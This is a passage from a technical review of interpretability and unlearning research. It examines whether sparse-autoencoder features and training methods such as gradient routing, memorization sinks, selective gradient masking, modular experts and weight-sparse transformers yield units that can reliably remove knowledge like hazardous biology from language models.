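The features depend on how researchers train the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary of one million features has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge, while its dictionary of 34 million has the feature for the bridge. Suppressing the broad feature to stop the model from mentioning the bridge would also affect the other attractions. But an editor who wanted to suppress tourist attractions in general would have to find all the narrow features in the larger dictionary, and could easily miss some.

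A narrow feature can also absorb part of a broader one, and the SAE's loss favors this. Suppose a model represents "tourist attraction" and "Golden Gate Bridge" as perpendicular unit vectors a and g. Text about the Eiffel Tower has activation a, and text about the bridge has a + g, because the bridge is also an attraction. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both activations perfectly.

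| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the attraction feature | a | a |
| Direction of the bridge feature | g | (a + g)/√2 |
| Total activity for the Eiffel Tower | 1 | 1 |
| Total activity for the bridge | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.4 |

The second dictionary has the lower loss because it describes the bridge with one active feature instead of two. Its encoder can keep the attraction feature inactive on text about the bridge by activating it only when a is present without g. Every text that activates the attraction feature is still about an attraction, so its top examples don't show that it misses the bridge.

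Both features are now poor handles. Removing the attraction feature doesn't remove the information that the bridge is an attraction, because the bridge feature carries it. Removing the bridge feature removes that information along with the information about the bridge itself. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by learning nested dictionaries, in which a small set of features has to reconstruct the activation by itself before larger sets add detail. This training favors keeping the small set's general features complete.

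The number of features the SAE allows to be active at once also matters. If it is too low, the dictionary mixes features that often occur together, so editing one would also affect the other.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They regard a dictionary as a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Bricken and colleagues had found, however, that some features recurred even in separately trained language models.

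A feature that appears in only one SAE run may still be a good handle, because an editor can add its direction to the activations and test the effect. But the editor can't assume that the feature is the model's only representation of a concept, or that it will appear in another run.

Some features also respond to a word's form instead of its meaning, as Ait Hou and Hwa found for words with two senses. This can make an edit look more effective than it is. The SHIFT method removes gender-related features from a classifier that had learned to rely on gender, and its success is a well-known argument for the practical value of SAEs. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that SHIFT's test was too easy, because removing features tied to specific words would have been enough to pass it. For example, deleting features for "he" and "she" could remove much of the bias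 on such a test without affecting less direct signs of a person's gender.

Researchers have trained SAEs while holding either the features' directions or their patterns of activity at random values. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on several tests of how interpretable the features are, how well they reveal a property of the text, and how well they support edits. On artificial data with known features, SAEs could reconstruct the activations well but still miss many of the true features. A successful edit through a learned feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a unit the model uses, just as successful edits at random attention heads undermined claims about where truthfulness is located.

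Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. An editor usually knows the target concept in advance and can collect examples of it. The editor can then use those examples to search a dictionary for a matching feature, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, or to compute a steering direction without a dictionary, by taking the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept.

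## Can a network be trained so that its selective units are reliable handles?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for units in a network that is already trained. A developer who controls the training can instead choose in advance which units will handle a subject, and delete those units later. For the deletion to work as an edit, the units should respond only to that subject, the rest of the network should work without them, and no other part of the network should store information about the subject.

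### Encouraging neurons to specialise

An early attempt changed only the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in feed-forward layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. Softmax turns the list into shares that add up to 1 and gives much larger shares to larger inputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons. If a feature gives each an input of 2, each gets a share of one half and outputs 1. If the feature gives one neuron an input of 4 and the other an input of 0, the first gets a share of 98 per cent and outputs 3.9. A feature therefore produces a stronger signal if it has its own neuron.

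In blinded tests, people could interpret substantially more neurons in models with the new activation function than in ordinary models, and performance hardly suffered. But Elhage and colleagues also found evidence that the function made some features easier to interpret by making others harder to find. Someone editing such a network could have better labels for many neurons and still not know what else those neurons represent.

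### Choosing where a network learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which part of a network learns from which text. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies that gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, each weight changes by

−η × m × gradient

where η is the learning rate, and m is 1 for weights that the text may change and 0 for the rest. The text still passes through the whole network, but only part of the network learns from it.

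To make a subject removable, Cloud and colleagues take three steps:

1. They add new neurons to some of the layers before training.
2. They train the network from scratch. On chosen words in texts labelled as being about the subject, they reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. They delete the new neurons and briefly train the network on other text to repair the damage.

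One test used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When all of those stories had labels, leaving them out of the training data was the most durable way to remove the subject. After a correction for general damage to the model, gradient routing resisted retraining on 64 forest stories only about as well as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on unwanted text.

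When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing did better than either alternative. With filtering, the whole model learns from every forest story the filter misses. With routing, the new neurons have already specialised in forests, so they also help predict the unlabelled stories and leave less for the original neurons to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

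Absorption also makes a unit less selective than its labels. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. They could make the model write about California by adding a number to that dimension. But the words most closely aligned with the dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida", so suppressing it might also affect what the model writes about those states.

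Cloud and colleagues tested how much damage deletion can do in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they trained the model for 32 steps on general text and then for 20 steps on two examples of hazardous biology. The table shows how far the loss was above its original value.

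| Test text | Right after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 words | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A rise of 1.69 means that this probability typically falls to less than a fifth of its former value. Deletion alone harmed general text more than biology, so it was not specific to biology. Biology was harmed more only after the repair, and by the end the typical probability was 17 per cent lower for biology and 3 per cent lower for general text. The last column was measured after both kinds of training, so it doesn't show how much of the biology each restored.

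### When other neurons rely on the deleted ones

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) offer an explanation for this kind of general damage. They wanted to remove stories that a model had memorised after seeing each one 128 times. They first let the repeated stories change only designated neurons in the feed-forward layers, and all other text change only the remaining ones. The model learned more slowly than usual, and deleting the designated neurons did more harm the longer the model had trained.

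The remaining neurons had never learned directly from the repeated stories, but they had learned while the designated neurons were active. Suppose the right answer to an ordinary text needs a score of 10, and the designated neurons happen to add 3. Training then adjusts the other neurons to add 7, so deleting the designated neurons leaves the score 3 points short. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. Other neurons can therefore come to depend on a neuron even when training controls what that neuron learns from.

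Their alternative lets most neurons learn from every text. In their small experiments, 70 per cent of feed-forward neurons were always active, and the rest formed a pool of "memorization sinks". Every text had an ID that switched on the same 30 per cent of the pool each time the text appeared. In the shared neurons, other texts keep overwriting the details peculiar to a repeated story, but those details can build up in the story's sinks, where few other texts disturb them. Each sink is inactive most of the time, which makes the shared neurons less likely to depend on it. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

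Deleting the sinks removed only part of the memorised text. An ordinary model had a loss of nearly zero on the repeated stories. In a model with sinks, deleting them raised this loss to about two-thirds of that of a model that had not memorised the stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. It did not harm predictions of new stories, and the models kept the benefit of having seen some stories repeatedly.

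The method still worked when 10 per cent of repetitions had wrong IDs, but it worked much less well at 50 per cent. Ghosal and colleagues left resistance to deliberate extraction for later work, so these results don't show how fast retraining would bring the stories back. The sinks are also a poor way to remove one story, because there are far fewer sinks than texts and each sink helps to memorise many texts, as in a population code.

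### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, combined routing with a safeguard against co-adaptation. The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for the target subject. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of training text differently.

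| Training text | Reserved part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Active and learning | Active but not learning |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | Active and learning |
| Unlabelled | Active and learning | Active and learning |

The method in the middle row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. It also applies the mask directly to the weight gradients. Cloud and colleagues had masked the activation gradients, which still let target text change some weights outside the chosen region.

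The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved part of the model for biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. After they deleted that part, the model predicted biology articles worse than models trained without those articles. It also did worse than a model whose training data left out medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology. Articles on other subjects contain some biology, which the reserved part can absorb but a filter that removes whole articles misses. The method also made the model slightly worse on general topics, by as much as losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute would.

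Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model after deletion performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. So less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these sizes are all tiny by current standards.

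They then retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out related subjects too | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Some of the resistance may reflect the model's weaker general performance. The researchers compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to make the two equally good at general topics, and the later stages of retraining looked much the same. They also expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

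### Larger models in 2026

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp alongside the main feed-forward layers. Each module is active on text about its own subject. On some batches of general text, training also activates a random module, so that the main network learns to work with or without it.

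A model's score on a subject is the share of an ordinary model's training that would be enough to match its performance. When only half the training data had labels, an 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on subjects whose modules were off, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A score of 0.60 may not reflect much knowledge specific to the subject, because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict a virology paper from other text. In a small test on children's stories, models that had never seen a topic scored about the same.

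With complete labels, the modules removed subjects about as well as filtering did at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and they resisted brief retraining about as well. Roland and colleagues trained each of the two largest sizes only once and did not test whether later instruction tuning would weaken the separation.

All these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of three existing models, including the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. These models divide each feed-forward layer into experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. In every layer, they copied the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. They then trained only the copies on hazardous text and only the originals on general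 text, apart from the router, which they trained on both.

Deleting the copies left much of the knowledge behind. In a model called Intern-S2, the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent; guessing would give 25. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9, so the copies did hold some of the knowledge. The rest remained in the original experts and in parts of the network that the relocation never changed. The researchers then applied RMU, a conventional unlearning method, to what was left. This lowered the score to 29.6 and accounted for about 70 per cent of the total fall.

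In Qwen3.5, deletion and clean-up together lowered the biology score from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent and the score on a general knowledge test from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Most of the general knowledge loss was in questions on biology and health, which may be unavoidable when the subjects overlap so much.

After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 42.8 per cent on hazardous biology, while a version treated only with RMU returned to 78.3. Intern-S2 did less well, rising from 29.6 to 55.0. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb what the model relearned. The public version does not include those experts. The test therefore shows that a developer can keep training the model without restoring much of the knowledge, but it does not show whether an outsider could restore it.

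### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited how many other units each unit can affect, without assigning subjects to units. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

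The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected units that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the text should end.

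Deleting a circuit's units from the full model severely impaired the circuit's task, so the task depends on them, but other tasks may too. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels of a circuit that counts brackets have 283 connections. Some units also respond to other things in ordinary code. Edits are still easier to check than in a normal network, because there are few enough connections to trace where a change could spread.

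These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Removing weights after training would take less compute, but it does not seem to be a good substitute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained vision transformer tended to make its circuits larger.

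A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that performed a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. In circuits for sensible tasks, some units did a different job than in the full model. For example, one unit showed whether the first person named in a sentence was female, but only when the units outside the circuit were switched off.

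An editor who relied on that circuit would misjudge what changing the unit does in normal use. Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits, not to sparse training, and adds that setting the other units to zero instead of their averages may have made it worse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time instead of starting from a task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

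### What each design guarantees

The designs differ in which of the three conditions they build into training and which they leave to chance.

| Design | Responds only to its subject | Rest works without it | Subject is nowhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | Encouraged | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Gradient routing | No, related subjects join it | Only after repair | Partly |
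| Memorization sinks | No, each serves many texts | Yes, in tests so far | Partly |
| Selective gradient masking | Trained for, if labels are right | Trained for, at a small cost | Nearly, in small models |
| Removable experts | Encouraged by the router | Mostly | No, needs further unlearning |
| Weight-sparse training | Often | Not guaranteed, but easier to check | Not addressed |

Even perfect masking guarantees only that labelled text did not change the other weights. Neither masking nor filtering can stop a network from inferring part of a subject from the rest of its training data.

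The methods that reserve units also need someone to choose the subject before or during training, and researchers have mostly used them to remove whole subjects. Deleting a biology module cannot correct an individual mistake about biology, and changing a weight inside the module could disturb other biological facts, as it could in an ordinary network. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that training networks to keep facts separate could make knowledge editing more reliable, but they did not test this.
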